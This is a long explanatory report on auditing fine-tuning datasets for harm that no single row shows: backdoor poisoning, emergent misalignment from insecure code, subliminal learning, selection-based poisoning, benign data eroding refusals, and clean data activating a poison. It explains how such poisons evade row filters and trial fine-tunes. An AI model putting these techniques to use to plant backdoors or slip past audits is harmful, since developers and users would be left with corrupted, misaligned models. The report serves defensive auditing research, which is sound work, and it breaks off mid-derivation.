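# Auditing Fine-Tuning Datasets for Harmful Patterns Spread Across Individually Benign Examples

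## Fine-tuning data, poisoning and the limits of checking one example at a time

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Companies use it to fit a general model to one task, tone or field of knowledge, and whoever releases the resulting model has reason to check how the data will affect it. The natural method, reading or filtering the examples one at a time and removing the bad ones, catches examples that are harmful by themselves but misses harmful patterns spread across many examples that are each acceptable.

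OpenAI ran into a harmless case of this. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors more and more often. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the GPT-5.1 launch. The company traced the habit to a training signal for a "Nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. Such answers can then end up in the fine-tuning data of later models. When staff searched the data for GPT-5.5, they found many rows with goblins and gremlins. Further investigation added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list of tics, while most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. A reviewer who read any one of the rows with these tics would have had no good reason to delete it, because a single "little goblin" does no harm and may even be charming.

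### Fine-tuning data and how it goes wrong

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a common format, a text file with one example, or row, on each line. Each row is a short conversation containing a user's message and the reply the model should learn to give. Some rows also include a system message, a standing instruction about how to behave. For example, the system message in a sample row from OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* sets up a factual but sarcastic chatbot called Marv. Training gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers to make replies like those in the file more likely.

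A model can learn a rule that no row states, because it picks up regularities that the replies share, including ones that the person who assembled them never noticed. The replies may come from human experts, company logs or a larger model whose answers the smaller one learns to copy. Fine-tuning doesn't take many rows. OpenAI's service accepts files with as few as ten, and the company reports improvements with 50 to 100.

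Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model learns a behaviour its developer does not want. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines it as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. One common aim is a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word or phrase. The trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, or users would discover the behaviour by accident, and this rarity also keeps it out of most tests.

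The poisoned share of the data can be tiny. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, reports a joint study by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which only 250 tampered documents created a backdoor in a language model. If those 250 were in a collection of a million, a reviewer who read 1,000 documents at random would have about a 22% chance of seeing at least one, and would still have to recognise it as tampered.

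The unwanted behaviour also does not have to resemble the training examples that caused it. Training on data with one narrow flaw can cause broad misbehaviour (emergent misalignment), and a model can acquire a trait from text written by another model even when the text is unrelated to that trait (subliminal learning).

### Who supplied the data, and what the auditor can see

An auditor may be dealing with a hostile customer, a contaminated source, or an unintended flaw. The available evidence differs a good deal between these cases.

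Some AI providers let customers fine-tune the provider's model on a dataset they upload. A hostile customer can use this service to remove the model's refusals and then ask it harmful questions. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) study this case in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. The provider can examine the dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned model before anyone uses the fine-tuned model. However, unlike the customer, it doesn't know how to bring out the harmful behaviour. A check is also of little use to the provider if it blocks many legitimate customers.

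OpenAI is closing this route. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, those without recent use of a fine-tuned model lost it on 2 July, and the remaining active customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Other services remain. In February 2026, for example, Microsoft was offering fine-tuning of both OpenAI's models and open ones.

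Contaminated data can also reach a developer who has no hostile customers, because developers routinely train on data that somebody else published. A Microsoft tutorial (2026), for example, shows how to fine-tune GPT-4.1 on medical article summaries from Kaggle, a public site for sharing datasets. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) treats poisoned datasets as a supply-chain threat to coding agents, which could let an attacker run code, among other results. In this case the auditor works for the developer who wants to use the data. Before any training, that developer may have only the data. A developer who plans to train an openly downloadable model also has the starting model, including its weights, and can pay for a trial fine-tune, a model trained on the suspect dataset only so that someone can examine it before release. A developer who fine-tunes through a provider's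 service can usually send prompts to the starting model but not inspect its internals, which rules out some methods.

Publishers commonly guard against tampering by posting a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file that the downloader recomputes and compares. As Vassilev and colleagues explain, this protects against someone replacing the content later. A matching hash does not show that the publisher's own copy was clean.

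The third possibility involves no attacker. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports results from fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on ordinary public datasets. After training on Alpaca, a widely used collection of instructions and answers, the model complied with between 34% and 59% of harmful requests, depending on the random seed of the training run. With Dolly, a similar collection, the range was 34% to 58%. After training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the figure was 0.3% in all three runs. Nobody built Alpaca to cause harm, so an auditor who looks for signs of malicious intent in it will presumably find none. The variation between seeds also means that the rows alone do not determine how large the damage will be.

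When a flaw is unintended, the auditor is often the developer, who can see the data, both models and the records of where the rows came from. The audit also tends to start with the model's behavior and work back to the data. OpenAI's staff first noticed references to goblins in the product's output, and by the time they found them in the training data, GPT-5.5 was already in training.

People who download a finished model are worse off than any of these auditors. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes them as having neither the poisoned examples nor an input known to set off the attack. They therefore can't use methods that look for suspicious rows.

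### Checks that judge one item at a time

A pointwise check judges each training example or model output alone. Providers commonly use two, one before training and one after. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes both for the GPT-4 family. Before training, a filter evaluates the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, and the job fails if the filter finds harmful content above a set severity. After training, an automated tester holds simulated conversations with the new model and checks its answers for the same four categories. If the rate of harmful answers is above an acceptable level, the customer cannot deploy the model. The second check adds up results over many answers, but it judges each answer alone and only against a fixed list of harms.

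Row filters stop careless or crude uploads and identify particular lines, but they also block people with good reasons to use the flagged data. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, describes a job that failed because the filter reported 70 instances of violence in the data. The organisation was building a classifier and needed those examples.

Suppose a filter gives each row *x* a score *f*(*x*) and rejects a dataset if any row scores above a limit. If every row in a pool passes, then so does every dataset assembled from that pool, whatever the proportions and however often a theme is repeated. Lowering the limit helps only if the harmful pattern raises the scores of individual rows, and a careful attacker will make sure it doesn't.

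*GradShield* (2026) compared the scores from OpenAI's moderation filter on two benign datasets and three harmful ones. The scores did not clearly separate the benign datasets from a mildly harmful one, and they failed completely on a dataset whose harm was only implicit. This is hardly a defect of the filter, which was built to find explicit harmful content, not to predict the effect of training on a text.

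Tests on the finished model have a different weakness, which is that a tester who doesn't know the pattern of an attack can miss the harm. Egler and colleagues put a standard set of harmful questions to models they had deliberately corrupted, and many appeared relatively safe. The harm showed only when the questions followed the pattern of the particular attack, for instance by including its trigger.

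*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), published by the UK AI Security Institute, showed that defences that look for individually harmful samples, whether in training or in later use, are limited in principle in how well they can prevent fine-tuning attacks.

### Auditing the dataset as a whole

A dataset-level audit examines many examples together, or their combined effect on a model. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), a study of poisoning that survives filtering, uses the term more narrowly, for defences that examine many samples to identify what to filter.

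One question in an audit is whether the dataset is dangerous. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), researchers had GPT-5 read a random sample of roughly 100 to 200 rows from a 1,000-row dataset, then report any problematic patterns and how common they were. For a dataset of flattering business advice, GPT-5 reported that the assistant endorsed opposite positions depending on how the user worded the question, and estimated the prevalence of this pattern at 95–100%. Detecting it requires comparing at least two rows in which the assistant agrees with users who hold opposite views, because either row alone looks like ordinary agreement.

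*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) also asks a model to read a whole dataset and predict what training on it would change. The grading scheme gives the auditing model half credit if it identifies the general area or mechanism but misses the specific target, and 0.2 if its answer is only vaguely related. A half-credit answer may be enough for a provider deciding whether to hold back a model.

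A developer who has paid for a dataset would rather clean it than discard it, so they also need to know which rows are responsible. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which studies models that summarise text, looks for rows with an unusually strong influence on the trained model, then uses further training to reverse their effect. The method is based on the premise that poisoned rows must have disproportionate influence for the attack to work well. That seems reasonable when a few strong rows cause the damage, but much less obvious when thousands of rows each contribute a little.

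An auditor can establish that a dataset shifts a model's behaviour without finding any row that is more responsible than the others. Ranking rows by suspicion doesn't show whether the dataset is harmful, because some row will always come first, even in a clean dataset.

### Measuring how well an audit works

Testers evaluate audit methods on data they already know to be poisoned or clean. Suppose a method assigns a suspicion score to each of 100 poisoned and 100 clean items, then flags every item that scores above a threshold. The counts below are invented.

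| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned items | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean items | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The detection rate is the share of poisoned items that the method flags, here 80%. The false positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags, here 5%. Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. The tolerable number of false alarms depends on how rare real attacks are.

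Detection rates can be measured per row or per dataset, and the two are not interchangeable. A method that flags 80% of poisoned rows may be excellent for detecting that a dataset is poisoned but inadequate for cleaning it, because the rows it misses may still be enough to cause harm. Egler and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which just ten benign-looking poisoned rows were enough to make a model answer arbitrary harmful questions.

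AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a method's scores separate poisoned items from clean ones without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random poisoned item scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting as half. With 100 items of each kind there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs, and if the poisoned item scores higher in 9,000 of them, with no ties, the AUROC is 0.9. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The curve plots detection rate against false positive rate as the threshold changes.

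One table of counts gives only a range for the AUROC. In the example, the 80 flagged poisoned items all score higher than the 95 unflagged clean ones, so the method ranks those 7,600 pairs correctly. The 20 missed poisoned items all score lower than the 5 clean items flagged by mistake, so it ranks those 100 pairs incorrectly. The order within the remaining 2,300 pairs is unknown, so the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.99.

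A higher AUROC does not guarantee better detection at the threshold an auditor would use. Egler and colleagues tested an AI auditing agent with different sets of tools. When the agent could only view training data, its AUROC was 0.849 and it detected 23.1% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. With the full set of tools, its AUROC was lower, at 0.811, but it detected 56.2% of attacks at the same false positive rate. These figures are uncertain because each configuration had only 100 audits of benign models, so a 1% false positive rate corresponds to a single false alarm. Those audits also covered only five benign datasets, each audited twenty times.

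## Kinds of harmful pattern that no single example shows

An auditor who examines many rows together still needs some idea of what to look for, and the known patterns vary widely. Sometimes the rows share a flaw that an expert could identify. In other cases every row is accurate and useful, and the harm depends on which rows appear together or which model wrote them. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* reports that Anthropic found after release that a business-skills dataset had made its commercial model Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, although the data looked like ordinary training material unrelated to honesty.

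### A narrow flaw that generalises

In the first report of emergent misalignment, in February 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming exercises. In each one, the user asks for help with some code, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

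In a sample row from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), the user wants a script that fetches alerts from a web address only if the address is approved. The assistant's pattern for approved addresses contains full stops that match any character, so some outside addresses get through. Someone reading only this row would see mediocre code. Programmers often make this mistake, and a filter for violence or hate has no category for it. To see the pattern, a reader must know enough about security to spot the flaw, then notice that thousands of replies contain flaws like it and none warns the user.

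The rate of misbehaviour depends heavily on the questions asked. The best-known figure, 20% misaligned answers, comes from eight questions that the original team picked after seeing the answers, because they found those answers interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on the 48 questions the team had chosen in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets, one with secure code and one that kept the insecure replies but changed the users' messages to request insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Neither produced broad misalignment. The educational control is more informative because its replies are the same as those in the harmful dataset. The secure dataset shares less than 5% of its prompts with the insecure one, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), so the two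 differ in their prompts as well as in the security of their code. Betley and colleagues suggested that the educational examples do no damage because the assistant's behavior can be explained without assuming bad intentions. A filter that scores replies without their prompts would give the harmful and educational datasets identical scores.

The educational dataset can also cause misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a later model, GPT-4.1, on it and found almost no misalignment on the usual questions. When they framed the same questions as class material, which resembles the training rows, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o. They call this conditional misalignment.

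Diluting bad data with good data can have a similar result. When the same team fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, the model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mix was insecure code. When the team used a system prompt to request answers in a code-like format, the rate was 22.3%, even when only 20% of the mix was insecure code. A clean result on standard questions is therefore weak evidence that a mixed dataset is safe.

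The flaw doesn't have to involve code, and it may hardly be a flaw at all. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compiles 49 dataset files from this literature, and 41 of the files reportedly cause the effect. They cover 19 domains, including medical, legal and financial advice, but also sport and aesthetic preferences. In one row of a dataset of unpopular tastes, the assistant says it likes out-of-tune recorder solos, which a reviewer probably wouldn't delete.

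Not every model becomes misaligned after training on the insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on it, and only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of two training runs. The subject of the data also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which the much smaller Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after insecure code but about 42% after medical data. Misalignment also appeared late in training. At the last checkpoint before it emerged, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average. An auditor who runs a short trial fine-tune on a small, cheap model could easily clear a dataset that would corrupt a larger one.

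Researchers only partly understand why fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can cause broad misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that different narrow datasets push a model towards a shared internal representation of general misalignment. They argue that this broad solution is more stable than a narrow one and fits the training data with less error. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified a small set of parameters that contribute to emergent misalignment in one domain and set them to zero before fine-tuning. In most cases this reduced misalignment even when they fine-tuned the model on a different domain, which also suggests a shared mechanism. If the mechanism is shared, an auditor may be able to test for it without knowing what the flaw in the dataset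 is.

### Harmless facts that add up to a persona

Every row can also be harmless in content. In a later study of what they call weird generalisation, Betley and colleagues trained models on outdated bird names, and the models took on a nineteenth-century persona. A single row looks like a quotation from an old field guide. The names all come from the same period, and the models evidently learned the period along with the names.

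A more troubling dataset from the same study has 90 questions whose answers fit the biography of Adolf Hitler, for example that the assistant's favourite composer is Wagner. The other 3,000 rows are ordinary, so the biographical ones make up 2.9% of the total. All 90 questions share an unusual formatting instruction, which becomes a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues report that when the instruction was present, GPT-4.1 models trained on this dataset gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers, and 11% of their answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The models behaved normally without the instruction.

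Many people like Wagner, so that fact alone doesn't identify anyone. But if each of ten such facts independently fits one person in ten, all ten together fit about one person in ten billion. A reviewer who checks each row separately and removes those that identify somebody would remove none of these. The auditor has to collect what the assistant tells users about itself and ask who would give all of those answers. The shared formatting in this dataset would help, since it distinguishes the 90 rows from the rest.

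Developers sometimes try to keep a model from learning a harmful pattern by adding an instruction to the training rows that makes the odd answers seem reasonable, for instance as role play. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with the biographical facts. In nine of ten training runs, the persona almost never appeared in tests without a system prompt. When they supplied the added instruction again, nearly 100% of the answers gave the name Hitler. Some unrelated instructions that shared a few words with the added one also brought the persona back.

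### Traces of the model that wrote the data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which a model's answers pass on a trait unrelated to their subject to a model trained on them. In their best-known experiment, they instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They then fine-tuned a student, the same model without the instruction, on those lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it was much more likely than before to name the owl. They got similar results when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait was misalignment instead of a favourite animal.

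A row in the owl dataset is a short list of numbers followed by a few more numbers, so reading it closely doesn't help. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the result. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* as showing that one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher, whatever its subject, moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's.

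A simplified case shows why. Let θ₀ be the parameters that both models start from, and let the teacher's parameters be θ₀ + *t*, where *t* is the small change that gave it the trait. On a given input, the teacher's output differs from the original model's by approximately *Jt*, where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. Now let the student start at θ₀ and take one gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. Its parameters change by *s* = η*J*ᵀ*Jt*, where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

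*t* · *s* = η *t*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jt* = η‖*Jt*‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length cannot be negative, so the step never leads away from the teacher. It leads towards the teacher unless the trait made no difference to the output on that input. This argument holds whatever the input is about.

The shared starting point plays a part because the same matrix *J* has to appear twice. A student with different parameters has a different matrix, and the overlap can then have either sign. Consistent with this, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) reports that subliminal learning appears most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same model. There are exceptions when the prompts cover a broad range of topics, as in *Phantom Transfer*.

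The theorem covers only how parameters move in a single small step, so it doesn't predict how much behaviour will change after thousands of steps. It also doesn't apply directly to the owl experiment, because the teacher there was only given an instruction, so it has the same parameters as the student.

For teachers that get their trait from an instruction, Hu and colleagues give a different account, in which fine-tuning trains the student to write as if it had received the same instruction. They prove that, under idealised conditions, no other instruction fits the teacher's data as well as the real one. They also measured the instruction's trace in number lists from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that they had instructed to love various animals. The model's average prediction error on unseen rows was 0.523 without an instruction and 0.410 with the original one. So the numbers carry information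 about the animal, but to measure it an auditor needs a suitable model and a good guess at the instruction, and may have neither.

It is hard to predict whether the trait will reach the student. Egan and colleagues cite two studies in which the trait disappeared when the system prompt in testing differed from the one in training. Hu and colleagues found models that showed no sign of subliminal learning under the usual training procedure but acquired the trait under a modified one. A dataset that proved harmless for one developer may therefore cause harm when another trains on it.

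The student may also acquire a trait related to the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". They measured how much training raised the probability of each of 30 possible answers, for 900 combinations of teacher trait and experimental condition. In 75.3% of the combinations, some other answer gained more than the one matching the teacher's trait. An auditor who suspects a particular trait should therefore also test for related ones.

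### Ordinary rows chosen to push one way

A poisoner can corrupt a dataset just by choosing which existing examples to keep. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) started with ordinary preference data, in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse reply, and used a method they call logit-linear selection to keep only some of it. Models trained on the selected examples acquired a favourite animal, replied in a language that did not occur in the data, or took on the persona of an evil ruler. Every selected example came from the original data, so an auditor who checked each one against it would find a match.

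The explanation rests on a hypothesis about how language models assign probabilities. Let *p* be a prompt, *r* a reply, and *s* a system prompt that would produce the behaviour in question, such as an instruction to love owls. The hypothesis is that, for suitable functions φ and ψ,

log Pr(*r* | *p*, *s*) ≈ ⟨φ(*s*), ψ(*p*, *r*)⟩.

Here φ turns the instruction into a list of numbers, ψ does the same for the prompt and reply together, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Lists of about 10,000 numbers capture much of the structure, according to lecture notes on the work by Syla and Li (2026). Subtracting the case without an instruction, written ∅, gives a measure of how far a row leans towards the behaviour:

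*c*(*p*, *r*) = log Pr(*r* | *p*, *s*) − log Pr(*r* | *p*) ≈ ⟨φ(*s*) − φ(∅), ψ(*p*, *r*)⟩.

For a preference row, the relevant quantity is the leaning of the better reply minus that of the worse one.

Even a row about tax returns will lean very slightly towards or away from a love of owls. Fine-tuning on prompts and replies raises the total log-probability of the replies, and under the hypothesis this moves the model in the direction of the sum of the rows' ψ lists. In an unselected dataset, small leanings in opposite directions can largely cancel, but if somebody keeps mostly rows that lean the same way, the leanings add up.

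Each row needs to contribute very little. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that leanings vary from row to row with a standard deviation of 1, and selection raises their average from 0 to 0.05. No individual row would stand out, but over 10,000 rows the leanings would add up to about 500. The total for an unselected dataset of the same size would typically be within 100 or so of zero.

The same formula applies to the owl numbers. When the instructed teacher writes the replies, the average of *c* is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is never negative. The rows therefore lean towards the teacher's instruction on average, even though no one selected them. The 0.113 gap between Hu and colleagues' two prediction errors reflects this lean.

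The theory also assumes that ψ changes little during fine-tuning and is roughly the same in different models. Syla and Li present this as a working hypothesis. If it holds, data selected using one model should also affect others. Aden-Ali and colleagues observed such transfer between model families, and Hu and colleagues observed it with subsets of a public preference collection that made models sycophantic or misaligned. Switching to a different starting model is therefore a poor defence here, although it often works against owl numbers.

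The method seems less effective on the prompt-and-reply data that most fine-tuning uses. Aden-Ali and colleagues note that such datasets are often less diverse, which leaves less to select from. When *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* applied a version of the method to ordinary prompt-and-reply data for eight behaviours, only four of the resulting datasets passed its final test for the intended effect.

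An auditor is most likely to detect selection when the original collection is available, because the evidence is in how the selected rows differ from those left out. Without the original collection, the auditor would have to know which of a vast number of possible behaviours to check, and how far a dataset that nobody had manipulated would lean towards that behaviour on average.

### Ordinary data that weakens refusals

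Llama-3.1-8B lost refusals after training on Alpaca or Dolly, with no attacker involved, and the problem is wider than this one case. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, a 2023 paper, reported that benign, widely used datasets could weaken a model's safety training, though less than harmful data did. Companies had by then begun to offer fine-tuning of models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

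The Llama figures come from *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, which examined 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open models. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Most of the runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. In the main set of LoRA runs, Alpaca produced a rise this large in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 of 21, and Code-Alpaca, a collection of programming instructions, in 15 of 21. Two sets of exam-style problems, in mathematics and medicine, mostly left refusals intact. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, in which the mathematics problems raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points. An auditor can therefore use a dataset's style only as a rough guide to its risk.

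The rows are requests for summaries, explanations and the like, with helpful answers. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 rows of Alpaca, it began to lay out a plan, though nothing in those rows suggests that robbing banks is acceptable. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, typical compliance rose by 22 points, 9 of them within about the first 200 rows.

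The fine-tuned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to each original model's representations and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, it separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of at least 0.9987 in every version. But just before the reply begins, the distance between the two kinds of request had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals. An auditor who checked only whether the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones would therefore miss the problem, while one who gave the model harmful requests and read the answers would find it.

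### Accidental correlations

Developers usually assemble training data from several collections, each meant to teach one thing, and the collections differ in ways that nobody intended. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced odd behaviour in Tülu 3, an open model, to its training data, which its developer, Ai2, has published. Tülu 3 sometimes answers formally worded questions with unrequested code. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single programming dataset.

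In another case, about 250 rows correct false claims about inventions. A typical question is when James Watt invented the airplane, and the reply correctly says that he didn't. After training, the model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Each row is correct, but the dataset has too few questions of the same form with a true premise. Murray and colleagues confirmed the cause by training models on altered mixtures. Removing some of the corrections or adding true examples made the model less likely to reject true claims, and it still rejected more than 90% of false ones.

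Such correlations can also reduce accuracy. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. In the same dataset, 65% of the replies use a software library for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run the library, so it sometimes invents the output. When the researchers added LaTeX to other mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model's use of the library rose by 50% and its accuracy fell.

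These failures are less serious than a model recommending violence, but the same mechanism can affect refusals. Murray and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming request that contained words such as "invoice" and "voucher". They could not trace the refusal to particular rows because the training data is not public. For an auditor who has the data, accidental correlations are probably the easiest of these patterns to find, since counting words and formats across the component datasets can reveal them.

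### Where each kind leaves a trace

This list is unlikely to be complete. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* used automated search to produce 6,575 datasets with unexpected effects, many of which fit none of the descriptions above very well. One dataset consists of everyday questions and answers, and a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies. For the kinds that are better understood, which methods might work depends largely on where the pattern leaves a trace. These kinds overlap. Old bird names, for instance, are visible both in the vocabulary and in what the rows have in common.

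| Kind of pattern | Where the trace lies | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental correlation | Words and formatting | Counts across the component datasets |
| Persona from harmless facts | Meaning of many rows combined | Asking who would give all of these answers |
| Narrow flaw that generalises | Meaning of replies together with their prompts | Expert reading of many rows |
| Subliminal learning | Statistics only | Probabilities under a related model, with and without the trait |
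| Logit-linear selection | Statistics only | Comparison with the collection the rows came from |
| Refusal erosion by benign data | Trained model only | Harmful requests put to the model before and after training |

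## Deciding which data to audit together

A new dataset and the existing training data can each pass an audit and still be unsafe when combined. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) describes poisoned datasets that have little or no effect by themselves but plant a backdoor when mixed with clean data of the same kind. A developer who audits a new dataset only before adding it to the rest could miss such a poison, because this approach assumes that clean data can only dilute a poison or leave it unchanged.

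### Clean data that activates a poison

The main experiment uses subliminal learning. Researchers instructed Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for users who gave a particular first name. The same model, without the instruction, continued lists for users who gave a different name or none. A filter kept only well-formed lists, so no row contained any German.

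A student model trained on 5,000 of the German teacher's lists never answered ordinary questions in German, even when the user gave the name. After the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, it answered in German 72.0% of the time when the user gave the name, and never otherwise. When they varied the poisoned share of a fixed total of 30,000 rows, the rate was 0% with all rows clean or all poisoned, and peaked at 58.7% with 30% poisoned. A second set of runs averaged 36.7% at that share and peaked with 35% of rows poisoned, so the rise and fall is more reliable than the peak's exact height or position. An auditor who ran a separate trial fine-tune on each of the two sources would find nothing wrong with either.

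The effect also appeared in settings that do not involve subliminal learning.

| What the model learned | Poisoned data without the matching clean data | With clean data | With clean data, trigger absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Nineteenth-century persona, from outdated bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% | At most 6.1% |
| Misaligned answers, from rows that game a test | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
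| Reading other digits as 7, in an image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% | At most 0.3% |

In the bird experiment, the clean rows gave names that are still in use. The persona rates are probably too high because the AI judge was lenient. A person checked 220 answers that it had counted as nineteenth-century and found a coherent persona in only 55.5%, although many of the others contained archaic or historical fragments.

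The misalignment experiment is closer to something a developer might do by accident. In the poisoned rows, a system prompt tells the assistant to game the criterion the user will judge its work by, and the assistant does so. The prompt is a precaution, like the instruction added to the biographical facts about Hitler. The clean rows are the original model's own answers to similar tasks under a normal system prompt. With 20% of the rows poisoned, the model gave misaligned answers to 15.7% of unrelated questions under the special prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. In one answer, it told a user to wait after a child might have swallowed a button battery. The increase is modest, and the figures come from the worst of five checkpoints in each run, but an auditor who trained on only the poisoned rows would have measured 6.7% and probably seen little reason for concern.

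Clarke and colleagues also tested number lists written by a teacher model that was misaligned only towards users with one first name. Student models trained on 300,000 of these poisoned lists alone reached a misalignment rate of 13.5% when the user gave that name. When the training set was the same size but mixed poisoned and clean lists, the highest average rate was 74.6% if the same teacher had written the clean lists for other users, and 33.6% if the original model had written them. In this experiment, neither the poisoned nor the clean lists had any visible connection to misalignment.

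Adding clean rows also lengthens training, which might have explained the results. To check, the researchers trained on the 5,000 German-teacher lists alone for 8,210 steps, as many as the largest mixture took, and still got no German. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones produced at most 4.0% German. They did not repeat the step-matched control for the smaller mixtures, but every run in the misalignment and digit experiments had the same number of steps.

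The kind of clean data makes a large difference. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions from Alpaca reduced the rate of German answers to 0%. Replacing half reduced it from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers. General instructions had no effect in the bird experiment either, and the modern names of the same birds had a larger effect than the names of different birds. For the digit classifier, adding correctly labelled digits of other kinds lowered the error rate to 6.2%. In the misalignment experiment, however, Alpaca raised the rate to 9.7%, while the school mathematics problems of GSM8K left it at 6.0%, slightly below the rate for poisoned rows alone.

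### Why contrast can strengthen a backdoor

Every poisoned row in the German experiment contains both a task, continuing a list of numbers, and a trigger, the name. Those rows alone don't show whether German goes with the task or the name. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model links German to the task because the task is the stronger feature in its representations and requires a smaller adjustment. Ordinary conversation doesn't involve continuing number lists, so the German doesn't appear there. The clean rows contain the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better explanation.

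They turn this into a ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line that penalises large coefficients. Let the full trait have size 1, and let *b*₁ and *b*₂ be the parts of it that the model attributes to the task and to the trigger. Apart from random noise, training then minimises

*n*ₚ(1 − *b*₁ − *b*₂)² + *q n*_c *b*₁² + *a b*₁² + *c b*₂².

The first two terms are the errors on the *n*ₚ poisoned rows, which should show the whole trait, and on the *n*_c clean rows, which should show none of it. The number *q* measures how closely the task in the clean rows matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger. The last two terms keep the model close to where it started, which has the same effect as adding *a* rows with the task and *c* rows with the trigger, all without the trait. Because the task is the stronger feature, *a* is much smaller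 than *c*.

At the minimum, both derivatives are zero, which gives

*n*ₚ(1 − *b*₁ − *b*₂) = (*a* + *q n*_c) *b*₁ = *c b*₂.

The trait divides into the part attributed to the trigger, the part attributed to the task and a part that the model does not learn. These add up to 1, so the trigger's part, which Clarke and colleagues call *L*, is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*_c)).

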